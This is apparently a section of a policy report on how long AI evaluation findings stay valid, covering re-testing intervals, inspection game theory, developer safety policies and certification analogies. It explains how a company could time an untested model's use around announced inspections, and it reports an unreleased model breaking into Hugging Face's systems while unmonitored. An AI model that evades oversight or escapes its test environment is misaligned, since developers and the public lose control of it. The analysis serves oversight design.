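The estimates also change quickly. A government that used AISI's November estimate and m = 4 could have scheduled yearly tests, then learned three months later that it needed one about every five months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten both of AISI's trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or a one-off jump. METR's estimate changed without any new models. Its doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when METR revised its task list and re-measured 14 models, which cuts the interval at m = 4 from 3.2 months to 1.8. Whoever sets the interval should recalculate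 it each time the estimate changes, and should probably use the faster end of the plausible range. For METR's 131-day figure, that range is 107 to 161 days, which gives an interval of 3.0 to 6.6 months.

### Which model is doubling?

These doubling times describe successive frontier models, each with new weights. They suit claims such as "no model that our companies sell can do this", or claims about whatever the company currently serves as Tern-4. A claim about the stored March version of Tern-4 needs a different rate, because its weights are fixed and it can gain only from better tools, larger budgets and better elicitation.

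Nobody has a good estimate of that rate. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two sets of testing software, and GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with one and 6.0 with the other. That is a difference of about 0.6 doublings, although the error ranges overlap and the gap nearly vanished on METR's newer task list. Token budgets can matter far more. In AISI's cyber tests, the larger budget was worth about 2.8 doublings of the estimated horizon for the best models. A finding made on the smaller budget with m = 4 would have had no validity window against a user with the larger one.

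If better elicitation doubled Tern-4's horizon once a year, the formula would give a 24-month window and a 20-month interval. But a frozen model's horizon tends to rise in jumps, and one good scaffold could use up the whole margin in the first month.

Both series are also limited to software or cyber work, so neither shows how fast models improve at biology or chemistry. Even within software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that AI agents did worse on messier ones. The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest, and AISI has only six tasks that long.

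The formula also applies only to a quantity that can keep doubling, which excludes a score on a question set because it cannot pass 100 per cent. If a score rises by a steady number of points a month, the window in months is the gap between the score and the threshold divided by that number.

### Findings that lapse without warning

Many of the causes in earlier sections are events rather than gradual growth: a silent update, a new scaffold, the release of a rival that works well alongside Tern-4. A simple way to model them is to give each cause a constant monthly rate and assume that the causes are independent. The rates then add up. These are invented:

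| Cause | Rate per month |
|---|---|
| Unreported change to the weights, instructions or filters | 0.08 |
| New tool, scaffold or elicitation method | 0.05 |
| Change in the baseline | 0.03 |
| Users growing more skilled | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.17 |

A rate of 0.08 means roughly an 8 per cent chance of the event happening in any month. If the total rate is λ, the chance that the finding still holds after t months is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. This chance falls to one half after 0.693/λ months, which is the half-life. With λ = 0.17, the half-life is about four months, and the chance that the finding still holds is 71 per cent after two months, 36 per cent after six and 13 per cent after a year.

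A government that wanted to be 90 per cent sure that the finding still held just before the next test would have to re-test every 19 days. Few could do that, so most would have to accept less certainty or remove some of the causes.

Under the growth formula, a finding stays valid until the window closes and then lapses, whereas here it is as likely to lapse in its first month as in its twentieth. Real findings probably fall somewhere between the two. The causes also aren't fully independent, since a major release by a rival can bring a new baseline and new scaffolds in the same week.

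The main weakness of this calculation is the lack of data. Suppose inspectors re-tested 20 cleared models after six months and found that 7 findings had lapsed. That would suggest a half-life of about ten months, but with so small a sample the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 25 months. Nobody seems to have published even 20 such re-tests.

### Announced and random inspections

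So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to evade the tests. Suppose Tern-4's company tells inspectors that it serves only the cleared version, but serves a stronger, untested one for three months each year. Inspectors can detect this only while it is happening. If they always inspect on 1 December, the company can run the stronger model from March to May and they will never catch it.

Suppose instead that inspections come at random, with the same small chance every day and an average of one a year. The expected number during a three-month breach is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. Four random inspections a year raise that chance to 63 per cent, and twelve raise it to 95 per cent.

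The inspector could instead promise exactly one visit a year on a random date. That would catch a three-month breach 25 per cent of the time if the company had fixed the dates of the breach in advance. But a company that saw the inspector leave in February would know that it was safe until January. With a constant daily chance of inspection, a visit in February doesn't change the chance of one in March, but about 37 per cent of years would have no visit.

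Announced inspections work better than random ones when the gap between visits is shorter than the breach. Six evenly spaced visits a year are two months apart, so they always catch a three-month breach, while six random visits catch it 78 per cent of the time. If a breach lasts one month and the company plans it around the announced visits, they never catch it, while the random visits catch it 39 per cent of the time.

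A low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large. With a 22 per cent chance of detection, a company that weighs only expected gains and losses would not cheat if the penalty were more than about 3.5 times its gain from an undetected breach (0.78 ÷ 0.22).

### What inspection games prove

Game theorists have studied this contest since the arms control debates of the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources and an operator who may break the rules each choose a strategy with the other's in mind. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, solved a version in which the operator cannot see the inspections. The inspector tries to minimize the time between a violation and its detection, while the operator tries to extend it.

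In the simplest case, a thorough inspection at the end of each year catches everything, and the inspector chooses when to make one extra inspection. A fixed date for the extra inspection works poorly because the company can plan around it. If the extra inspection always comes at the end of June, the company can gain six months by starting to cheat on 1 January or 1 July. Any other fixed date leaves a gap of more than six months either before or after the extra inspection.

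The best strategy is to draw the inspection date at random, so that the chance it has already happened is −ln(1 − t) once a fraction t of the year has passed. This chance reaches 100 per cent at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspection always comes by about 19 August. A date just before that cutoff is about 2.7 times as likely as one in early January. The inspector doesn't need to come after the cutoff, because the year-end inspection is close enough to keep any later violation short.

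With this lottery, a company that starts cheating at any time before the cutoff goes undetected for an average of 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months, and one that starts later goes undetected for less time on average. No other lottery gives a lower maximum average. The inspector can publish the odds, since knowing them does not help the company.

A handful of possible inspection dates gives most of the reduction in expected detection time. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) calculates this time for different numbers of dates. Converted to months of a year, it is 6.0 with two possible dates, 5.5 with three, 4.7 with twelve and 4.5 with a hundred. An inspectorate that can only travel on the first of the month would therefore take about 0.2 months longer on average to detect a violation than one with a hundred possible dates.

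Random dates lose their advantage if the company can see the inspection happen. It can either start cheating in January and expect to be caught on the average inspection date, or wait for the inspector to leave and start that day. The expected periods of undetected cheating under these two strategies add up to twelve months, so one of them is always at least six. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) finds that when the operator can adapt like this and inspections can happen at any moment, fixed dates are as good as any lottery. This favours remote testing of AI models, because an inspector who sends test questions from an ordinary customer account may go unnoticed, whereas a team that arrives at the company's offices will not.

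All of this assumes that the test is accurate. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, allow the extra inspection to miss a violation or raise a false alarm. If it misses 30 per cent of violations and raises no false alarms, their formula gives an expected detection time of about six months, so the misses cancel out the gain from randomness. A 5 per cent rate of false alarms barely changes the result by itself, but the company learns from a false alarm that the inspection is over and can start cheating at once.

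These games mostly treat one side's loss as the other's gain. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* doubts that this is realistic, because both sides want to avoid false alarms and most operators obey the rules. Models that include legal behaviour give more encouraging results. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that an inspector who commits in advance to a random schedule can deter the operator from cheating for as long as inspections remain. Other games, such as the one in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), model whether the inspector finds the violation before a critical time. These are more relevant if a few weeks of access to a dangerous model would be enough to do the damage. Nuclear inspectors work to similar deadlines.

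Random test dates help only against someone who would plan around a known schedule. An outside programmer who publishes a new scaffold doesn't time the release to avoid the inspector, so a regular schedule is fine when a finding lapses for that reason. A treaty would need both scheduled full tests for gradual change and unannounced checks on whether the company still serves the model it declared.

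### What frequent testing costs

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers often get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access times that companies and testers have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot checks, so it is only a rough guide. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

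Cutting the test from two months to one week would lengthen the interval by about seven weeks, but a test that short may underestimate the model. Charnock and colleagues report that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new evaluations, build scaffolds or re-run failed tests. If the one-week test finds that Tern-4 can handle two-hour tasks when it can handle four-hour ones, the true m is 2 instead of 4. At a four-month doubling time, the true window is then four months shorter than the calculated one, while the shorter test saves less than two months.

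Very thorough tests have the opposite problem, because they can take so long that little of the window is left when the results come out. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from its first session to publication. With m = 4 and a four-month doubling time, the window would have closed at about the time of publication.

Longer tests also burden the company. Charnock and colleagues note that its staff have to supervise the testers, that a release may be delayed, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer matches the released one. A periodic re-test of a model already on sale has no release deadline, and testers can reuse much of their earlier work. The number of tests is harder to reduce. A country with ten models, each needing a two-month test every four months, would need five teams working all year, or eleven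 at the 1.8-month interval.

Engineers met the same trade-off with equipment whose failures show up only when somebody checks it. Roeloffs (1963), in *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*, studied how to schedule checks when each check costs something and so does an undetected failure, and Parmigiani (1996) extended the problem to tests that take time and make mistakes. A rough version works for Tern-4:

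1. If a test costs c and happens every T months, testing costs c/T a month.
2. A lapse happens on average about halfway between tests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 months. If each such month costs h, lapses cost about λhT/2 a month.
3. The total is smallest when T = √(2c/(λh)).

With λ = 0.17 and an undetected month ten times as costly as a test, T is about 1.1 months. If the test becomes four times as expensive, T only doubles, to 2.2 months, because it grows with the square root of the test's cost. A high test cost therefore justifies less of an increase in the interval than it might seem to. The formula is an approximation that works best when few findings lapse between tests, and the cost assigned to a month of undetected weapons uplift is a political judgement.

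Inexpensive checks between full tests can reduce how often full tests are needed. In the invented table, unreported changes account for 0.08 of the total lapse rate of 0.17. If an inspector detected every one of them at once and ordered a re-test, the rate of unnoticed lapses would fall to 0.09 and the half-life would rise from about four months to nearly eight. The hourly comparison of outputs described earlier could catch some of these changes.

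## Existing rules on when an AI model must be re-tested

The rules that developers already follow mostly set re-testing intervals of three, six or twelve months, rounder numbers than these formulas produce, and they name events that require earlier re-testing. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted its safety chapter. OpenAI applies the Code through its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

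| Rule | On a schedule | On an event |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Updated report every 6 months on a company's most capable models, with three exceptions | Lighter tests at trigger points the company chooses; full re-assessment if the case for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the report | Update if the case is materially undermined; optional lighter tests |
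| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Report every 3 to 6 months on all publicly deployed models | Separate analysis of a new model that is "significantly more capable" than any already analysed |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Full assessment after 6 months of accumulated improvements | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" |

These rules mostly require a new assessment or report, which doesn't always mean a new test. A company that follows the Code doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Anthropic has to publish each model's evaluation results in a report, but its policy sets no maximum age for them, so a foreign government that receives a report dated October would have to check the report for the test dates.

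### The EU's trigger points

A company that signs the Code must write a framework for managing risk and give it to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models. The framework must list the points at which the company will run lighter tests, such as automated question sets. Companies can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing budget or access to tools. Tern-4's company might choose to test every three months, each time the token budget doubles and whenever it adds a built-in tool. Another company could choose far fewer points if it justified them.

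The lighter tests need not meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, which include strong elicitation and, in most cases, outside evaluators. They help the company decide whether it needs a full assessment. A company must carry out a full assessment before a model first goes on sale, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

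1. A condition that the company itself named in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and computing have changed materially or will do so.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. Something has cast serious doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have materially improved.

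The first ground could be the most useful for a no-uplift finding. In its report on each model, a company must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail. Tern-4's company could write that its finding holds only while customers can use no more than 50 million tokens per attempt and no public scaffold raises the March version's score by more than 8 points. An outsider could then check whether either limit had been passed. But a company could also write "if capabilities increase significantly", and people would probably disagree about when that had happened.

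The fifth ground covers events outside the company, such as a university publishing a better scaffold. It also covers findings that were wrong when made, because a new method may reveal something the old one missed.

If a company wants to release a change that undermines its own case, it must finish the new assessment first. If something else undermines the case, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" from when it becomes aware of the problem. That deadline would have helped little with the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, because Anthropic failed to notice them for weeks.

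Requiring companies to finish re-testing before release can cause long delays. If most evaluations need 20 business days, each material change is delayed by about a month. A company that updates its model every two weeks could not keep up, so it has a strong incentive to decide that a change is not material.

### The six-month update and its exceptions

The six-month update applies only to models among a company's most capable on the market. Even then, the company can skip it in any of these cases:

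- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and computing have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, for every risk the company has identified.

Suppose Tern-4 goes on sale on 1 January and the company plans to release Tern-5 on 25 July. The first update on Tern-4 is due on 1 July, but the company can skip it because Tern-5 is less than a month away. After July, Tern-4 may no longer count as one of the company's most capable models, in which case its six-month updates stop. People may keep using it for years. The five grounds still apply, but somebody has to notice when one is met.

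The exception also relies on a plan that can change. OpenAI, for instance, held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If Tern-5 were delayed to December, the update on Tern-4 would presumably become due again under the Code, but the text sets no new deadline.

A company also owes no six-month report on a model it has not changed. Tern-4's company would owe none even if users had learned to get far more out of the model. Only the fifth ground would cover that case.

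Under the Code, signatories must offer enough independent evaluators free access to the model's strongest version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. It may not block publication of their results, but it can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days. A university group with this access could test Tern-4 with a new scaffold and publish the result.

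### "Changed" and "materially changed"

OpenAI's framework follows the Code closely, but some of the wording is looser.

| | EU Code | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Gives the AI Office an updated report | Decides whether an update is needed |
| No update needed if | Capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and computing "have not changed" | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
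| Lighter tests | The company "will" run them at its trigger points | The company "may from time to time" run them |
| The company's own changes | Assessment finished before release | Assessment finished before the report is updated |

Suppose Tern-4's score on the cyber tasks rises from 30 to 34 per cent over six months, and the danger level is 50 per cent. Read literally, the Code's first exception would no longer apply. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could call the rise immaterial and skip the update. That wording is practical because any large model that receives updates will change a little, and no test could prove that it hadn't. But OpenAI's framework gives no number for "material", so a treaty partner would not know whether the company would ignore a rise of 4 points or one of 14 points.

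OpenAI's exception also mentions only capabilities. If the company connects a model to new tools without changing the weights, it could argue that the model's capabilities are the same. But elsewhere the framework lists a new integration that materially increases risk as a reason to update the report, so adding a dangerous tool should still prompt an update.

These differences may matter less than they seem, because OpenAI describes the framework as a public summary of a longer document written for the EU. That document may be stricter, and if OpenAI relies on the Code, a summary cannot weaken its commitments. But a foreign government can read only the summary.

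The framework is also OpenAI's compliance document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). In it, OpenAI promises to update reports only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. The only fixed schedule it ties to the Californian law is for reviewing the framework itself, at least once every 12 months. Such a review might lead to better tests, but it would not show whether a particular model had become more dangerous.

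### From numbers to judgement

Anthropic has tried several kinds of rule since 2023 and gives some of its reasons in its policy's list of changes. Its first policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a requirement to re-test after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both is a fourfold increase. Post-training enhancements are improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.

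According to Anthropic, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This experience is evidence for the trade-off described in the previous section, though Anthropic benefits from testing less often.

The compute trigger adjusted to the pace of progress without anyone having to revise the schedule. Elsewhere, the policy uses a ninefold increase in effective compute in a year to illustrate the normal pace. At that pace, a model line would reach the fourfold trigger after about 7.6 months, so the six-month rule would usually apply first. If progress doubled, which the policy defines as 81-fold growth in a year, the model line would reach the trigger after about 3.8 months.

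Compute is a rough guide to danger. It doesn't reflect how long a released model can work on an answer, and a fourfold increase in compute may raise the danger a lot in one weapons domain and little in another.

Anthropic's changelog lists no change to these numbers in the 2025 versions, 2.1 and 2.2. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version relies on Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. The policy is stronger than the Code in this respect, because a model stays covered when a better one arrives.

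Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A new filter setting or a longer time limit on an existing model does not clearly count as a new model, so any analysis of such a change would probably wait until the next Risk Report.

That wait can be longer than six months. If Anthropic publishes a report on 1 July that covers the situation on 1 June, the report may leave out a filter that the company loosens on 2 June. The next report could come as late as 1 January, seven months after the change. The policy commits the company either to keep to the safeguards it has described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. Unless the company announced the change separately, a treaty partner could therefore go seven months without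 learning of it.

### Five changes to Tern-4

Suppose Tern-4's company followed each set of rules in turn. The table shows what five changes would require.

| Change | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety fix | Lighter test if the company chose updates as a trigger point | Possible lighter test | Next Risk Report |
| Tenfold rise in running time | If material, full assessment before release | Full assessment if the case fails | Next Risk Report, unless it counts as a much more capable new model |
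| New laboratory tool | If material, full assessment before release | Full assessment if it materially increases risk | As for running time |
| Strong rival publishes its weights | No specific trigger | No specific trigger | Next Risk Report, if relevant |
| Serious incident | Report to authorities within days; full assessment if the case fails | Same triggers, without specific deadlines | Next Risk Report |

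**The safety fix.** If the company fine-tunes Tern-4 to refuse more requests, a quick test is worthwhile, even though nobody would expect the change to make the model more dangerous. As noted earlier, even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Under the Code, the fix also changes the model's tendencies, so the "not changed" exception no longer applies. The company will owe an update at the six-month mark unless another exception applies.

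The Code lists more computing at the time of use as a possible material change. At the rate in the earlier cyber example, a tenfold increase would raise Tern-4's score by about 18 points, from 30 to about 48 per cent. The company could still say the model was below the danger level of 50, but most of the safety margin would be gone. OpenAI's examples of a material change include further training but not more computing at the time of use, although its general rule could cover it.

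Connecting a model to a laboratory tool can move it into a higher risk tier without any change to its weights. OpenAI's top biological tier includes a model that could complete the whole process without human help once connected to equipment. The rules work best when the company adds the tool. If a customer connects Tern-4 to laboratory equipment, the Code's third ground applies, but the company may not know about the connection. OpenAI's example covers only integrations into its own systems.

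No rule treats a rival's release of a strong open-weight model as a reason to re-test other companies' models. This is mostly reasonable for a finding with a fixed baseline, but the rival's model might work dangerously well in combination with Tern-4. The fifth ground in the Code could cover that case if Tern-4's developer thought to check. A rival's release can also reduce a company's duties, because a developer need not follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. Anthropic has to compare its models with competitors' only when it relies on the marginal risk analysis described earlier.

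A signatory must report an incident to the authorities within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. These deadlines are for reporting the incident, and the new assessment has no fixed deadline.

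For weapons, the most valuable part of this ground is that it includes near misses and similar models. If police arrested somebody who had planned an attack using a rival's similarly capable model, Tern-4's company might have to re-assess Tern-4 before anybody misused it. Anthropic's policy has no trigger of this kind, but the company uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

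### Can many small updates escape?

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. The company built automated tests to keep up. Frequent small improvements are a problem for any rule with a threshold, because each one may fall below it.

Suppose Tern-4's company updates the model every two weeks, and each update raises its score on a suite of 200 cyber tasks by one percentage point, starting from 30 per cent. With 200 tasks, two scores around this level must differ by about 9 points to be significantly different statistically. If the company compares each version with the one before, every comparison will probably show no significant change. After 20 updates, or 40 weeks, the model reaches the danger level of 50 per cent without having triggered anything.

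If the company instead compares every version with the original, the change should become significant at about the tenth update, after 20 weeks, when the score is 40 per cent. The company then gets a warning halfway to the danger level from the same tests at the same intervals, because the reference point does not change.

The Code has two protections of this kind. First, the company has to judge whether the model has changed since its last report, so small changes count together. Second, the rules for a "similarly safe or safer" model make it hard to approve a chain of new versions by comparing each one only with the one before. A company may treat a new version as similarly safe if it scores no higher than a reference model on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and if nothing else suggests a material rise in risk. It may disregard minor increases in capability.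 But the reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code was published.

If version 1 of Tern-4 had the full assessment and version 2 was excused from part of it, the company should have to use version 1 as the reference for version 3. It might argue that version 2 did complete the full assessment, with the exemptions the rules allow. This argument seems weak, since the Code treats exempted parts as work still to be done if the reference model loses its status. It would help if the AI Office explicitly ruled the argument out.

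A company can use a model from before the Code as a reference even if nobody fully assessed it, but the new model must score about the same as the reference or lower. This requirement seems to limit the risk from the exemption, because a much stronger model cannot qualify.

OpenAI's wording also seems to count changes since the report was last updated, so its small updates add up too. It is unclear how large the total must be to require a new report. If the company privately treated any change under 15 points as immaterial, Tern-4 could rise to 44 per cent without needing one.

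Under Anthropic's current policy, the reference point for judging a new model is the most capable model whose risks the company has analysed in any public document, including the system card that comes with a release. If Anthropic publishes a card with every small upgrade, each card raises the reference point, and no upgrade ever looks significantly more capable than the last. This would be harmless if each card contained thorough tests, but less so if Anthropic cleared each model mainly by comparing it with the one before. If Anthropic updates a model without a card, the reference point stays where it was and the gains accumulate. Either way, the model has to appear in a Risk Report within about seven months.

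The rule Anthropic dropped in February was probably the best protection against small updates. It required a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, even if no score had changed, so nobody had to decide whether the improvements were material.

All of these rules depend on the company's own count of its updates. The output comparisons described earlier could provide an independent check. If an outsider detected nine lasting changes to Tern-4 in six months and the company's report to the AI Office described only two new versions, the AI Office could ask about the other seven, which might have been caused by new server software.

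### Is six months the right interval?

A fixed six-month interval is the same however close a model is to a threshold, so a company could fairly object that it is not based on risk. Under the growth formula, with a four-month doubling time and two months each for the test and the response, a six-month interval suits a model about 6 times below the danger threshold. With a doubling time of 89 days, the model would have to be about 11 times below the threshold. Six months is far too long for a model at half the threshold, and re-testing a model 50 times below it that often may be a waste of effort.

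One advantage of a schedule that isn't tied to risk is that outsiders can check it. A missed date is obvious, but a government can't easily tell whether a company has correctly judged that nothing material has changed. The Code already gives up some of this advantage by allowing exceptions to spare companies unnecessary work.

The Code also contains most of what a risk-based schedule would need. Companies must estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the test, under-elicitation and failing safeguards, and they must consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The AI Office could use these estimates to ask for a shorter interval when a model is close to the next tier. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer,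 but the company dropped the number in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, announcing that it had paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It was also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

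Monitoring changed the most. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires automated monitors that check every token during reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and add about 20 per cent to the computing cost. A re-testing trigger based on a model's expected ability would have the same weakness, because it could miss a model that is stronger than expected.

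On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

These reviews add triggers early in a model's life, which is when Astra's cyber ability first worried the company. They do less for a no-uplift finding about a model already on sale, because public release is the last of the three stages and no further review of this kind follows. OpenAI now monitors most outside use of its frontier models, which could reveal misuse that calls for a new assessment. It has also let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase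 of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they could help to keep a safeguard finding current but would not necessarily measure weapons uplift.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new *Preparedness Framework* by the end of November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI was still using the old ratings on 5 November, when it classed GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, as Critical. When the new version appears, a government that relies on an older finding will have to check whether "High" and "Critical" still mean the same thing.

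On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an industry-wide rule that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Like effective compute, perplexity is a number that outsiders could compare across models, and a company would find it harder to dispute than "materially changed". But it would be a poor trigger for re-testing a released model because it measures only the model's predictions. Tern-4's perplexity would stay the same if its company let it run ten times longer or connected it to a laboratory.

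## Certificates and post-market surveillance in other industries

The EU Code, OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy all let a test result stand without an expiry date. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and security software have dealt for decades with products that change after approval, or whose environment changes. They use expiry dates, rules on which changes need fresh approval, requirements to monitor products in use, and powers to restrict or withdraw approval.

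### Medical devices in Europe

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices above the lowest risk class after examining the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. COCIR's *Re-certification under the MDR and IVDR* (2025), a trade association guide, explains that certificates last five years, after which the manufacturer must apply again even if the device hasn't changed. The notified body then concentrates on changes since the last certificate and on experience with the device in use, rather than repeating the whole assessment.

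According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a certificate is valid for the period stated on it, up to a maximum of five years. A treaty could copy this by setting a maximum life for all findings and letting inspectors set a shorter one for a model close to the danger threshold.

If the manufacturer makes a substantial change in the meantime, the notified body has to approve it and can record the approval in a supplement, which is valid only as long as the main certificate. Under the same rule, testing an update to Tern-4 could not extend the validity of the June finding.

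The manufacturer also has to collect complaints and reports of injuries. Under the EU regulation as adopted in 2017, it must summarise them for riskier devices in a periodic safety update report. The report is due every year for the riskiest classes and at least every two years for the class below. It includes sales volumes and an estimate of how many people use the device, so that readers can judge how common injuries are. If a notified body finds that a device no longer meets the requirements, it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

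Renewals can overwhelm the people who handle them if many certificates expire at about the same time. When the EU replaced its old medical device rules, 21,376 certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and 26 May 2024, about four in five of them in the last five months, according to a Council of the European Union document. Notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, could not have replaced them all in time, and the EU extended the deadlines. An AI agreement that started the validity period of every country's findings on the same day would create a similar queue, with far fewer qualified testers.

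### Aircraft designs without an expiry date

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The certificate normally has no expiry date and lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it. The FAA relies instead on controlling changes and responding to defects.

The changed-product rule governs changes to a certified design. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) justified it by a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to older ones, which also fairly describes how companies now update AI models. The current text, *Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR (the US government's online collection of its regulations), requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the standards in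 force on the date of the application. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) clarified that the applicant doesn't have to certify the whole aircraft again.

An older standard may still apply if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect the area the standard covers, or if the newer standard would add little to safety or be impractical. The FAA judges significance by considering a change together with earlier relevant design changes, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by dividing a big change into small ones. A change also counts as significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

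Suppose the treaty parties cut the permitted margin from 10 per cent to 5 after Tern-4's June finding, and the company gives the model a laboratory tool in October. Under a rule like the FAA's, the biological finding would have to meet the new margin. The cyber finding could stay under the old margin if the tool had no effect on hacking.

The aviation rule works because engineers can trace how a heavier engine loads a wing. Nobody can yet trace the effects of fine-tuning in the same way, so testers would have to treat the whole model as the "areas affected" by new weights. The rule would save them work when tools, filters or time limits change, but very little when the weights change.

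When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order on what every operator must inspect, repair or stop doing. The type certificate can stay in force meanwhile. After the FAA approves a design change, the manufacturer must make the details available to operators. Under the regulations in the eCFR, this duty also covers improvements suggested by experience in service, even when nothing is unsafe.

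The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to a design first certified in the 1960s. After one crashed in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to a fault in the flight controls. Regulators grounded the fleet only after a second crashed in March 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the fault faster than the two crews did, so part of the safety case was wrong from the start, and the first directive did not remove the danger.

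A directive would be easy to apply to a hosted model like Tern-4, because its company and the few cloud firms that resell it could all switch off a tool on the same afternoon. If the company had published the weights, a regulator could still issue the directive but would have no list of operators to send it to.

### Security certificates and the patch problem

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory examines a named version in a stated configuration, and a national body issues the certificate, which now normally lasts five years. Participating governments accept each other's certificates, at least at the lower levels of scrutiny. A state would want other parties to accept its no-uplift finding in roughly the same way.

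The certificate also states how strong an attack the product can resist. Evaluators rate attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they require. An AI tester could describe elicitation in similar terms. A foreign government would learn much more from "resists a skilled team with six weeks and 50 million tokens per attempt" than from "passed".

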